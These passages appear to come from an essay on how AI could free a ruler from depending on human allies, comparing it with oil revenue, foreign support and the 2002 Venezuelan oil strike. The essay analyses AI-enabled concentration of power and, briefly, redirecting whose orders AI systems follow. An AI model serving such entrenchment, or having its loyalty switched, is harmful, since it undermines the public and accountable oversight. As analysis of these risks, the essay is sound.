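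Stopping an essential industry does not always force out a leader. In December 2002, managers and workers at Venezuela's state oil company went on strike to remove President Hugo Chávez, then an elected leader. Oil output collapsed for weeks, but Chávez kept the army's support and survived. He dismissed roughly 18,000 employees, and the company lost much of its expertise. The strikers could together stop an essential system, but they could not govern or command troops. AI technicians without armed allies might fail in the same way, and a ruler might accept years of worse performance to be rid of them.

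AI differs from oil revenue and foreign support mainly in the range of allies' work it could replace. A ruler with oil money still has to hire people, and anyone he hires to watch the others might also betray him. If he could buy capable machines instead, he would need far fewer people for policing, administration and advice. No oil-funded or foreign-backed ruler has had that option, so these cases cannot show what would happen if AI replaced nearly all of a ruler's allies. They are more informative about partial replacement, in which a ruler gains power over his old allies but comes to depend on new ones.

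AI might also be harder to take away than oil revenue or foreign support. Oil prices fall, and both superpowers cut support to many client rulers around 1990, which may have given those rulers' allies a chance to recover some influence. A ruler who has trained AI systems and enough chips to run them can keep using them for some time after a supplier leaves. His allies would then have to wait for the hardware to fail or find someone who could change whose orders the systems follow.
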